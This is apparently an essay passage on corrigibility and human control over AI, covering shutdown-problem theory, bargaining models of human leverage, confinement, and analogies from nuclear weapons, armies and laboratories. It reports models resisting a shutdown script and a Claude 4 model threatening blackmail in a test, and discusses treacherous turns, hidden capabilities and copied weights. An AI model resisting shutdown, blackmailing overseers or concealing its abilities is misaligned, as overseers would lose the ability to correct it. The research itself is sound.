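The game also assumes that the robot is already trying to serve the human, which, as *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out, is a difficult open problem. Even a robot with that aim may resist shutdown if it knows things the human does not, as Garber and colleagues show in work cited by *The Oversight Game* (2025). For example, a hospital system might have test results that justify an unusual dose, while the doctor on duty sees only the dose and would stop it.

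Finally, her decision is the robot's only source of information about what is good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on what else the system can learn from. This seriously limits how well the argument applies to language models, which have already learned a great deal about human preferences from human writing.

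### Corrigibility

Some researchers wanted a system that would accept correction without first deciding whether its overseer's judgment was good enough. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. It at least tolerates their attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It also repairs or reports broken safety measures, and ensures that any systems it builds accept correction too.

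Soares and colleagues doubt that uncertainty about goals would be enough to make a system accept human authority. They imagine an AI told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to stop it by saying that they are dissatisfied. The AI might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and try to find out, yet still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because its uncertainty doesn't extend to the goal its programmers mistakenly gave it.

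They then tried to design a goal that would make an agent obey a shutdown button without trying to influence whether anyone pressed it. If the agent expects 100 points from its normal work and would get only 20 for shutting down on command, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If it would get 150 for shutting down, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing harm until they do. A reward of exactly 100 removes both incentives, but only until the points it expects from its work change. If good luck raises them to 1,000, the agent again gains by preventing shutdown.

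Armstrong had proposed a way round this in *Utility indifference* (2010). Armstrong imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The threat would not stop an AI that could seize the explosives or control the person, so Armstrong wanted to make the AI indifferent to whether the explosives went off. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, an agent that shuts down receives continually updated compensation equal to what it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button.

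This removes any reason to pay for a change in the chance of a press. It also makes the agent plan as if nobody will ever press the button, which has two bad consequences:

- The agent will not accept even the smallest cost to keep shutdown working. If it writes software for a fleet of construction machines, it will leave out the code that makes them stop on command if this saves it a moment.
- The agent gains by arranging its own shutdown when things go badly. Suppose a coin toss will earn it 10 points for heads and nothing for tails, so that watching the toss is worth 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the only cases without a press are heads, and it values the plan at 10. A more powerful agent could take wild gambles in the same way.

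Shutting down is also hard to define. An AI halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped its machines at once, but part of the AI could have to keep running for days to take the building down safely. In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements.

### Later proposals

One response is to give the system shutdown as its goal. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, argues that such a system would act as a tripwire, because if it worked out how to escape human control, it would turn itself off. Soares and colleagues had warned that it might manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein considers that problem less serious than they did, though an overseer would still have to worry that the system could frighten her into doing so.

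The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed an agent that prefers one outcome to another only if both last equally long, so it has no reason to prolong its own operation. Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, where they could collect coins and press a button that extended the game. The agents learned to choose almost randomly between short and long games, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose.

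The drawback is that longer games often offer more coins. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long one 100, an ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100, while Thornley's agent averages about 50. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad calls this a high "safety tax". The loss might be smaller in practice if people kept the system running, since the agent's indifference does not stop it from working well while it runs.

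Other proposals aim to cover more of the original requirements. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts shutdown, and an extension that covers new agents it builds. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims to prove that a small set of utility functions guarantees corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game where the players have incomplete information. Such proofs apply only to agents that have the specified goal, and developers cannot write a utility function directly into today's language models, which they shape by training.

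Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggests that training might produce corrigibility. As *The Veto Variable* describes his argument, developers would reward deference and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown, and accepting correction could become a stable habit. The paper treats corrigibility as the best reply to its thesis that human power to override an AI system is a disadvantage to that system, whatever its goal. Training could make deference common, but it is harder to show that the habit would survive in situations unlike those in training, including any real opportunity to escape human control.

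### How much resistance have researchers seen?

Thorstad reviews the experiments as a sceptic. In one, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems and told them partway through that requesting another problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, still managed to keep answering questions between 88% and 95% of the time.

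Clearer instructions greatly reduced the resistance. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when they added that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, which was to keep requesting problems. Giving the models a reason for the shutdown also eliminated it, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them.

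A conflict between two instructions explains these results better than a drive to survive does. In another experiment, a model in Anthropic's Claude 4 family read fictional emails saying that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. That threat is harder to explain as confusion about instructions, but the test was also contrived. All these models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of what more capable models would do.

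Thorstad also questions the theory. Thornley proved, under six assumptions, that an agent that expects to do better if nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably try to prevent the press. Thorstad replies that this ignores how a request can change what the agent does. A dog would rather eat something it has found in the street, but may still drop it when told to. Likewise, an agent that cares about people should treat an urgent request to stop as evidence that something is wrong, as the agent does in the off-switch game. It may also dislike disobedience in itself.

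Another theorem, by Krakovna and Kramar, assumes that after training, an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal consistent with that training, regardless of how the goal applies to new situations. Under most of these goals, the agent would avoid shutdown when it faces a choice it has never seen. Thorstad considers the assumption implausible because models generalise. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

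Thorstad asks whether systems would resist shutdown when continuing would cause an existential catastrophe, and he finds little evidence that they would. But an overseer with final authority must also be able to stop a system for ordinary reasons, such as a suspected error or a change of plan, and sometimes for bad reasons. A system that obeyed only emphatic warnings of disaster would be consistent with much of Thorstad's argument, yet the overseer would not have final authority over it.

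### A bargain between people and AI

So far the question has been whether a system would accept authority because of its goals. A system with very different goals might still cooperate because it needed people or had something to lose. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, examines how long that could last. Mutualism is the biologists' word for a relationship that leaves both partners better off than they would be without each other. Leverage is what one party can withhold from the other or make it lose. The argument has four premises:

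1. The relationship counts as mutualism only while people are better off than they were before AI.
2. People stay better off only if they have enough leverage over the AI or the AI is sufficiently aligned with them, meaning here that it gives enough weight to their welfare.
3. As AI becomes more capable, people's leverage becomes too small.
4. The AI stays aligned only while people or other systems reliably penalise misaligned versions of it.

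Mohseni uses a mathematical model to show that the relationship between people and AI stays good for people only if they have leverage over the AI or the AI is aligned, and that keeping it aligned requires reliable penalties. Mohseni also assumes, without deriving it from the model, that people lose leverage as AI becomes more capable. Together these imply that once AI is capable enough, the relationship stays good for people only while the AI remains aligned.

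In the model, people and the AI divide one unit of resources. People's welfare from a share x is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their welfare was about 0.63. If AI raises s to 5, people reach the same welfare with a share of only 0.2, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. They can therefore give up as much as 80% of the resources without being worse off than before AI.

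People have two kinds of leverage. The AI may be less productive without them, and they may be able to damage it if the two sides fail to agree. Mohseni uses θ for the fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep without people, so 1 − θ is the fraction that depends on them. γ is the damage people could do, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources at full productivity. Proposition 1 implies that an AI with no concern for people will leave them better off than before only if 1 − θ + γ exceeds the share they need, here 0.2. This assumes that keeping people working takes no more than that share.

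If the AI would lose half its productivity without people, its dependence alone is enough. If it would lose only a tenth, people must also be able to make it lose more than 10% of its possible output. A fully independent AI leaves them that much only if they can make it lose more than 20%. That last arrangement may be peaceful, but Mohseni does not count it as mutualism, because the AI would do better if people did not exist.

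Greater capability does not affect the first kind of leverage. An AI that became a thousand times more productive but still lost half its output without people would have just as much reason to keep them well off. Capability directly affects the second kind. If people can destroy 30 units of output and the AI can produce 100, γ is 30%. Once the AI can produce more than 150, the same damage is less than 20% of its output, which is no longer enough.

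Even an AI that needs people may not treat them well. The condition in Proposition 1 makes a good agreement possible, but a much stronger bargainer needs to offer people only what they would get if talks failed or what keeps them working, whichever is more. If failed talks would cost people half of their earlier welfare, they might accept an agreement that lowers it from 0.63 to about 0.32. Both sides would gain by agreeing, but people would still be far worse off than before AI existed.

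Once the AI needs nothing from people and they cannot hurt it, only its concern for them can keep them above their old standard. Mohseni uses α for the weight that the AI puts on human welfare, from 0 to 1. With s at 5, α has to be above 0.76 when the AI's capability is 10 and above 0.997 when it is 1,000. Mohseni warns that these thresholds depend on the units. Their rise towards 1 depends on the AI's demand for resources growing without limit relative to people's needs, which might not happen.

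The premise about penalties concerns AI systems that compete and spread. A selfish version that leaves people nothing keeps more for itself than one that leaves them 20% of the resources, so the selfish version spreads unless the expected penalty is more than 20%. If monitors catch half of the selfish systems and take 30% of what those systems hold, the expected penalty is 15%, and selfish systems take over. If the monitors take 60% instead, the expected penalty is 30%, and selfish systems die out. But if the monitors come from the same population of AI systems, this works only while selfish systems make up less than a third of that population. Developers that plan to have their models police one another should probably worry about this, although they also choose which models to copy and retire, and Mohseni counts that choice as a penalty.

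### Does leverage have to shrink?

People still build, power and repair the computers that AI runs on. Mohseni thinks this dependence would end if AI could do all human work and robots could run the whole supply chain for computing, but accepts that new tasks for people might keep appearing. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that people could still have well-paid jobs when AI is better at everything, because the supply of AI is limited and it would pay to reserve it for work where its advantage was greatest. Mohseni notes that Smith makes an exception for a world where the energy and land that support people would produce more if used for computing.

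Human productivity could grow as well. In the example above, people's ability to do damage fell from 30% of the AI's output to 10% when the AI's capability tripled. If s also tripled, from 5 to 15, the share people needed would fall from 20% to about 7%, so their leverage would still be enough. Mohseni responds to this kind of argument that technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only so far.

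The computer scientist Yann LeCun rejects the idea that people and AI systems would bargain with each other. In *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, the journalist Billy Perrigo quotes him as saying that AI systems "will be subservient to us", because people set their goals and would not make domination one of them. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he adds that intelligence is not linked to wanting to take over, and that the desire to dominate is a trait of social species with hierarchies.

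LeCun is probably right that a machine would not inherit an ape's desire to dominate. But Russell's coffee-fetching robot has no such desire and would still do its job better with its off switch disabled. LeCun's stronger claim is that people set the goals. The breaches of 2026 count against a simple version of this claim, because OpenAI set its agents a test and they attacked another company, which OpenAI did not intend. If developers did learn to set goals precisely, the second party in Mohseni's model would be the people who controlled the AI, and everyone else would depend on their goodwill.

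Matthew Barnett argues, in Mohseni's account, that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. As the economy grows, people who want only a comfortable life need a smaller share of it, and an AI with limited goals might never need that share. Mohseni accepts this for an AI that can get everything it wants without touching what people have. But an AI with open-ended goals could hurt people without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy. Mohseni also points out that the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, which required no hatred of horses.

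Barnett's argument is weaker still as a defence of human authority, because an AI may have to give up more of its own goal to accept correction than to feed people. It could leave everyone rich and still refuse to be overruled. Mohseni adds a version of the model in which people value being able to correct the AI. If correction has half the weight in their welfare and the AI is fully achieving its own goal, the AI accepts human control only when α is at least 0.17 if people would correct it 10% of the time, and at least 0.64 if they would correct it 90% of the time. More effective oversight therefore requires more concern for people. In the off-switch game, a better judge gives the robot more reason to wait because the robot's only goal is the human's good, whereas the same judge would be a bigger obstacle to a system with a goal of its own.

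The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights to own property and make contracts, so that humans and AI systems gain more from continued trade than from conflict. According to Mohseni, they set aside the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans". The proposal seems promising for less capable systems, since a system that expects to trade next year has a reason to keep its agreements this year. But these rights would also reduce human control, because a system with its own money could hire people or rent computers. Once the gains from trade were gone, someone would still have to enforce the law. If another AI did this, people would depend on its concern for them instead.

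Mohseni's model also shows that some people have more leverage over an AI than others. If an AI can buy the same labour from several groups, it can play them off against one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. A company that controls scarce chips has much more leverage, and could remain prosperous until the AI was almost independent, even after most other people had lost their bargaining power.

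### Options, motives and time

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to prevent an AI from going rogue. Developers can try to control its motives, so that it would not seize power even if it had the chance, or control its options, so that it never has the chance. This is close to Bostrom's division between motivation selection and capability control. Carlsmith includes making deals with an AI, as well as blocking its paths to power, among the ways to control its options.

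Confinement limits a system's options, and Mohseni's model helps explain why that matters, although it does not include confinement. While a system runs only on its developer's machines, the developer can make it lose everything by switching it off, so γ is close to 100%, far above the 20% in the example. If the system copies its weights onto somebody else's computers, the developer could lose that leverage within a day. Slow capture would erode it more gradually.

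Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to rely on limiting what a system can do. They argued against building a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a smarter system might find a way past limits that looked solid to the people who made them. This is a convincing reason to work on a system's motives, but not to do without confinement, since nobody can yet confirm that those motives are good.

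Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system would resist human authority if it could, and that confinement has a 5% chance each year of failing against such a system. The 5% figure assumes that people keep improving the barrier as systems grow more capable. The chance of losing control is then 0.5% in the first year, about 4% over ten years and about 9% over fifty. Confinement greatly reduces the early risk, but in the long run the risk approaches the original 10%, which depends only on the system's motives. If the developers used the first two years to build a replacement with only a 1% chance of resisting, the total risk would stay below 2%, however long the replacement ran.

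The developers would learn little from the system's good behaviour during those two years. A system with bad motives has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to avoid correction and then stop, a pattern Bostrom called a treacherous turn. If such a system never slips, two years of good behaviour leave the chance of bad motives at 10%. If it has a 20% chance of slipping each year, they reduce the chance of bad motives only to about 6.6%. The developers would learn more from methods that do not rely on the system's choice of how to behave, such as examining its internal workings.

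Mohseni similarly holds that leverage in general gives people time to build tools for verifying alignment and enforcing commitments. A party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later, so people who foresee a bad bargain may halt development that would have benefited both sides. A binding commitment could prevent that, but people should secure any commitment from the AI while they can still halt its development, because they would get worse terms once it had more bargaining power.

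Mohseni also warns against a rule that halts AI systems merely for being capable. Such a rule gives every capable system that values continuing, including a well-aligned one, a reason to hide its ability. People could then not tell how much time they had left, and could not treat the concealment as proof of bad motives. Developers could weaken this incentive by also considering evidence of alignment when deciding whether to halt a system, so that a capable system could gain from an honest test.

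## Lessons from weapons, armies and laboratories

Nobody has yet held authority for decades over a machine more capable than its overseers, so most arguments about whether people could are theoretical. But governments have long controlled nuclear weapons and armies, and laboratories have confined dangerous viruses and new kinds of organism. These efforts have gone on long enough to show which controls lasted and which failed, although each differs from AI in ways that limit the comparison.

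### Nuclear weapons

A government with nuclear weapons wants them to work whenever it gives the order and never at any other time. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, calls this the always/never dilemma, because a measure that helps meet one demand often makes the other harder to meet. A lock that stops a rogue officer can also stop a loyal one whose radio is dead. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* (Milan, 2016) quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan, who writes that American politicians asked their commanders to do the impossible, which was to keep forces ready to strike at any hour, even after a devastating attack, yet never have a serious accident or an unauthorised launch.

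In the United States the president has final authority over the use of nuclear weapons, but an attack could kill the president before any order went out. President Eisenhower therefore gave senior commanders advance permission to use them in some circumstances, an arrangement called pre-delegation. According to Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, commanders could act if Soviet or Chinese forces attacked the United States or a major American force and there was no time to reach the president. Their authority lapsed as soon as they could reach him again. Eisenhower repeatedly narrowed the wording so that nobody would act on a misunderstanding or over a minor clash. Even so, the commander in Europe could have answered a conventional invasion of West Germany with nuclear weapons on his own judgement.

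Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, report that up to seven commanders at times held pre-delegated authority to use nuclear weapons between the Eisenhower and Ford presidencies. They say pre-delegation costs almost nothing, keeps legal authority with the president and makes it pointless for an enemy to attack the leadership. But a commander who may have to act alone must have everything needed to issue a valid order, so he can also issue an unauthorised one that looks valid to everyone below him. Pre-delegation therefore cannot work alongside a lock that needs a code from the president. The United States reportedly planned to withdraw some or all of these powers in 1976, and the public does not know whether any remain.

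Locks of this kind are called permissive action links. They keep a weapon from working until somebody enters a code. American inspectors in Europe had found allied aircraft standing ready with nuclear bombs on board and a single young American sentry to keep control of them. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision to fit locks to all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, including those in American hands. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims, in order of difficulty:

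- to stop one deranged individual;
- to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
- to stop American or allied troops from using a weapon without orders in a crisis or a battle;
- to make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it by force.

Wiesner thought the available locks would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter troops, but that nobody could fully achieve the last aim without more research. He also pointed out that any level of command could hold the code. If the officer guarding the weapon held it, the weapon would be as ready for use as it was without the lock. Whoever has the code has practical authority over the weapon, and that may not be the person who ordered the lock.

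### The all-zero codes

Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that the Air Force installed locks on the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, but that until 1977 the code was eight zeros, which all the crews knew. Blair writes in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that he told this to Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s. McNamara had believed the locks were working and was shocked.

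The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied by citing a technical manual, in force in 1973, under which the switches would normally be set to 00000000. The launch checklist had no step for entering any other code. He also quotes the official history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, on a 1977 programme to remove the enabling code from the launch centres so that crews would have to receive it with their orders.

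In *The secret code is 00000000*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) says that Blair confused permissive action links with "use control systems", which block the launch of a weapon and not the working of its warhead. This corrects the name of the lock but doesn't affect the rest of Blair's claim. The digits also matter less given the history's reference to the launch centres' "independent launch capability", which means that before 1977 the crews already had whatever code they needed. Two officers still had to turn their keys, but the lock gave the president no extra control over them.

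According to Blair, the command made the change because it wanted to save money with fewer crews, which meant letting one officer sleep on duty. That broke the rule that two people must always watch each other, so the command needed a technical barrier to replace it. F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button* says the National Security Agency and Strategic Command now supply the enabling codes. The limit became stricter over the decades, but for at least part of that time a defence secretary relied on a barrier that did not exist.

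### Near-accidents

*A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) summarises two theories of accidents that Sagan compared using the American nuclear record. According to high reliability theory, a well-designed organisation can run very dangerous technology safely if it trains constantly, duplicates important parts and learns from its mistakes. According to the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accidents theory, serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a failure in one part immediately affects others.

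Sagan expected neither theory to explain everything, but found that the American system had all the features of the pessimistic one. In 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps towards exploding. A single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. In June 1980 a faulty chip produced a false warning of a massive Soviet missile attack. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells Sagan's account of a missile test at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The test had been scheduled before the crisis, and the base went ahead with it although crews had by then put nuclear warheads on other missiles there. A Soviet observer could have mistaken the test for an attack.

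Adding safety equipment does not necessarily solve the problem. *Limits of safety*, a conference abstract about the same research, explains that extra devices in a complex organisation often share a hidden flaw and fail together. It adds that staff learn too little from near-accidents because they have their own interests to protect.

Despite this record, no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, as Rowan (2015) notes in *A Perfect Record*. Sagan himself concludes that the armed forces did worse than the public knew but had "more success than we should have reasonably expected". Eighty years without such an explosion imply, with 95% confidence, that the average annual chance was below about 3.7%, which is a weak guarantee for something that could kill millions. Sagan wanted the burden of proof to fall on anyone who claims that people can manage these weapons safely forever.

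Unlike a warhead, however, an AI system could search for a way past its own locks, and later systems could learn from earlier ones' failures. A warhead is also useful to its owner while locked, because its main purpose is to deter. An AI system has to run to be useful, so its owner must unlock it every day. A company that sells AI agents therefore continuously faces the "always" half of the nuclear dilemma, the need for the system to work whenever it is wanted, and will be tempted to make its locks trivial to open, like a launch code set to all zeros.

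### Armies

Soldiers can make plans, and they usually have far more weapons than the civilians who command them. Yet in many countries, civilians have kept final authority over the military for generations. The United States, for example, has never had a military coup.

Samuel Huntington, in *The Soldier and the State* (1957), credited this to professional officers who stay out of politics. Feaver thought that was too trusting. His *Armed Servants* (2003) treats civilian control as a principal-agent problem, with civilians as the principal and the armed forces as the agent. The agent can "work", which means doing what civilians want in the way they want it, or "shirk". Shirking usually takes milder forms than a coup, such as exaggerating the cost of an operation a general dislikes, leaking a plan to a newspaper or carrying out an order slowly. Civilians choose how closely to watch and whether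 to punish, and both have drawbacks. Feaver argues that civilians have a right to be wrong, so an officer who knows better should still obey.

On this theory, officers obey when they expect to lose more through punishment than they would gain by getting their way. Suppose getting its way is worth 10 to the army, punishment is a loss of 30, and civilians detect half of all shirking and punish every case they detect. The expected loss is 15, so the army obeys. If officers come to believe that civilians will punish only half of the cases they detect, the expected loss falls to 7.5 and no longer deters them. Civilians may not notice the change, since they are watching as closely as before.

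President Truman showed that he would punish defiance when he dismissed General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. MacArthur had publicly opposed Truman's policy in the Korean War and was much more popular than the president. He gave up his command and went home. He could protest, but he had no reason to think other officers would follow him against the president.

Roman emperors were less secure. The Praetorian Guard, which protected them, was by far the strongest force in the capital. In March 193, guardsmen murdered the emperor Pertinax, who had reigned for less than three months and had tried to restore discipline in the guard. According to the historian Cassius Dio, a senator at the time, the guard then auctioned the throne. Didius Julianus won by promising each guardsman 25,000 sesterces, and reigned for about nine weeks. Septimius Severus, who commanded legions on the Danube, marched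 on Rome and took power. He summoned the guardsmen without their weapons, surrounded them with his own troops and dismissed them all. Severus's legions were able to punish the guard, but he kept the throne for himself and recruited a new guard from those legions.

The sultans of Egypt tried to secure loyalty through training. They bought boys from abroad, mostly Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, converted them to Islam, trained them as cavalry and freed them. These soldiers, the Mamluks, had no family or following in Egypt and owed their careers to their master. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought large numbers of them because he trusted them more than other troops. He died in November 1249, during a French crusader invasion. The Mamluks helped defeat the crusaders. In May 1250, after al-Salih's son and heir, Turanshah, had begun to favour his own men over the Mamluks, they killed him.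 One of their commanders soon became sultan, and Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottoman conquest of 1517.

This is the closest historical parallel to training an AI system to accept authority. The training worked, as far as anyone can tell, for the man who paid for it, but it failed when authority passed to someone else. A developer whose system reliably defers to its current managers should therefore ask what the system would do after a takeover, a change of government or a dispute over who is in charge.

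Stable civilian control depends on arrangements that Rome and Egypt lacked. Legislatures approve the army's budget, officers change posts every few years, and no single unit is strong enough to seize the state. Anyone planning a coup has to recruit others, any of whom may report it. If a plot needs 20 officers and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, it stays secret only about 12% of the time.

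Copies of one AI model might not protect people in this way. They have the same weights, so if one would join a plot, the others probably would too, and the chance that the plot stays secret might be much closer to 90% than to 12%. An AI system also doesn't need food, wages or a retirement in the country it has betrayed. But a developer, unlike an emperor, can test the system in invented situations, restore an earlier version and, as long as it holds every copy, stop them all at once.

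### High-containment laboratories

Laboratories confine dangerous viruses with sealed cabinets, filtered air, protective clothing and rules about what may leave the room. The director normally decides what work goes on, and a national regulator can withdraw permission. The World Health Organization gives advice but cannot close a laboratory.

The SARS epidemic, which killed nearly 800 people, ended in July 2003. Over the next nine months, the virus infected laboratory workers in three cities. In Singapore, a doctoral student fell ill after working on West Nile virus. Investigators found that SARS virus had contaminated his samples and that the laboratory's safety standards were poor. In Taipei, a scientist at a military laboratory with the highest level of containment infected himself while hurriedly cleaning up spilled waste. He flew to a conference before he knew he was ill.

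The worst escape happened in Beijing in the spring of 2004. Staff at the National Institute of Virology had treated a batch of SARS virus to kill it and moved it to an ordinary laboratory without properly checking that the treatment had worked. Two researchers fell ill, and the infection spread to seven other people, one of whom, a researcher's mother, died. The public announcement came about four weeks after the first researcher developed symptoms. Several senior officials lost their posts.

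In Singapore and Beijing, people handled the virus with too little protection because they did not know that live virus was there. Equipment was not the main problem in any of the three cases, so a regulator who inspected only the air filters would have found little wrong.

At Pirbright, in southern England, the barrier itself leaked. In August 2007, cattle on a nearby farm caught foot-and-mouth disease, which is harmless to nearly all people but ruinous for farmers. Laboratories kept the strain, but it no longer circulated among animals. A government research institute and a vaccine company, Merial, both used it at the Pirbright site. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, concluded that live virus had probably seeped out of old, damaged drains and that construction vehicles had then probably carried contaminated soil past the farm. The disease reached eight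 farms, and the outbreak cost the government and the livestock industry about £150 million.

People at Pirbright had known for years that the drains needed work, but had not agreed on who should pay. The agriculture ministry was in an awkward position because it licensed the site while funding research there. After a further review, the government made the Health and Safety Executive responsible for inspecting such laboratories. In this case, a limit became tighter after a failure. The case also shows why one organisation should be responsible for the whole barrier, including the parts outside the laboratory.

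In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, the virus infected and killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham. Investigators never settled how it had reached her. Laboratories around the world then destroyed their stocks or gave them up, and by the mid-1980s only two, one American and one Soviet, officially held the virus. There has been no known escape since. Reducing the number of places that held the virus probably did more to prevent escapes than any improvement in their equipment. But in 2014, staff clearing a storeroom near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, some still containing live virus.

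A forgotten copy of an AI system's weights, like a forgotten smallpox stock, can be as dangerous as an official one, and weights are much easier to duplicate. Tests give less assurance about AI systems than about smallpox samples. If technicians thoroughly test a properly treated sample and nothing grows, they can be fairly confident that it is harmless, because a virus cannot delay its growth until the test is over. An AI system that behaves well in a test may behave differently once its overseers move it somewhere less secure.

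### The rules on genetic engineering

In the early 1970s, scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that they might accidentally create a bacterium that spread cancer genes or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried them most. They could not enforce the request, but almost all scientists appear to have complied.

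About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the strictness of confinement matched the estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments would have to wait. Besides physical barriers, they proposed biological ones, using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

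The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules in June 1976. The rules set four levels of physical containment, added requirements for using weakened bacteria and banned some experiments. NIH had final authority over scientists it funded because it could take away their grants. Companies that did not use its money could choose whether to comply. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to copy the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the material when they realised this.

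Evidence then accumulated that the dangers were smaller than scientists had feared. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the usual laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever genes it received. NIH also commissioned a direct test under its strictest containment. Researchers put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria hardly ever infected the mice, but tiny amounts of the virus itself did.

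NIH relaxed the rules in 1978 and several times afterwards. By the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions, while work with dangerous organisms still required strict confinement. Scientists have since done recombinant DNA experiments on a very large scale, and no known epidemic has come from the sort of accident that worried Berg.

Between 1976 and 1982, NIH relaxed its rules openly, after scientists had looked for the feared harm under strict confinement and failed to find it. Someone who compared only the rules from those two years could mistake the change for a limit that had failed through drift. Drift did occur at NASA, where people grew used to damaged seals without settling whether the damage was safe. An AI developer that relaxes a limit could be doing either, and outsiders need to see its evidence to know which.

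The scientists at Asilomar had several advantages that AI developers lack. A few hundred laboratories did most of the work, one agency funded many of them, and a delay of a year or two did them relatively little harm. The hazard also stayed the same while people studied it. The mouse experiment was convincing because bacteria do not behave better when observed, and *E. coli* would not become more capable by the next year.

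### Rost's argument about comparable understanding

In all four cases, the people in charge could understand what they were controlling, or could find someone they trusted who did. Truman knew less about warfare than MacArthur, but other generals could advise him. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government implicitly depend on this. They assume "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity in how rulers and ruled think, and nobody has had to defend the assumption because it has always been true.

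Rost imagines a superintelligent system with a limited role in government, such as checking that countries obey a treaty. People can override it or dissolve its role, and they must renew its mandate at intervals. He assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job. Unlike the usual confined system, this one governs people, but their power to override it raises the same difficulties. Rost tries each of six tests on an existing institution, then applies them all to this arrangement.

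| Test | What it asks | Existing institution | Result for the superintelligent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons it gives for its decisions? | A risk-scoring tool in American criminal sentencing | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can others see what it does, make it explain itself and penalise it? | Central banks | Fails at present, though technical progress might help |
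| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators and modern emergency powers | Unsolved, and depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people prevent it from interfering with them as it pleases? | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | National parliaments' right to object to EU proposals | Fails, though better institutions might help |
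| Resilience | Can everything else continue if it fails? | Financial regulation after the 2008 crisis | Fails, though better institutions might help |

The dictator in the table was a Roman official given sweeping powers in an emergency, for at most six months. Cincinnatus reputedly took the post in 458 BC, won his war and resigned after 16 days. Rost thinks such restraint depended on a society that expected the dictator to step down and could punish him if he refused. Julius Caesar, whose army made him hard to punish, became dictator for life.

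Rost's most useful finding is that the checks on an AI system can all fail together. A central bank's reasoning may be obscure, but legislators can still question its governor, watch inflation and appoint somebody else, so one check can work when another does not. But if people cannot judge what an AI system is doing, its explanations mean little to them, they cannot tell whether it deserves a penalty, and they don't know when to object. Suppose three independent checks each catch 70% of serious abuses. Together they miss 0.3^3, or about 3%. If all three work only when people understand what happened, and people understand 70% of cases, they miss at least 30%.

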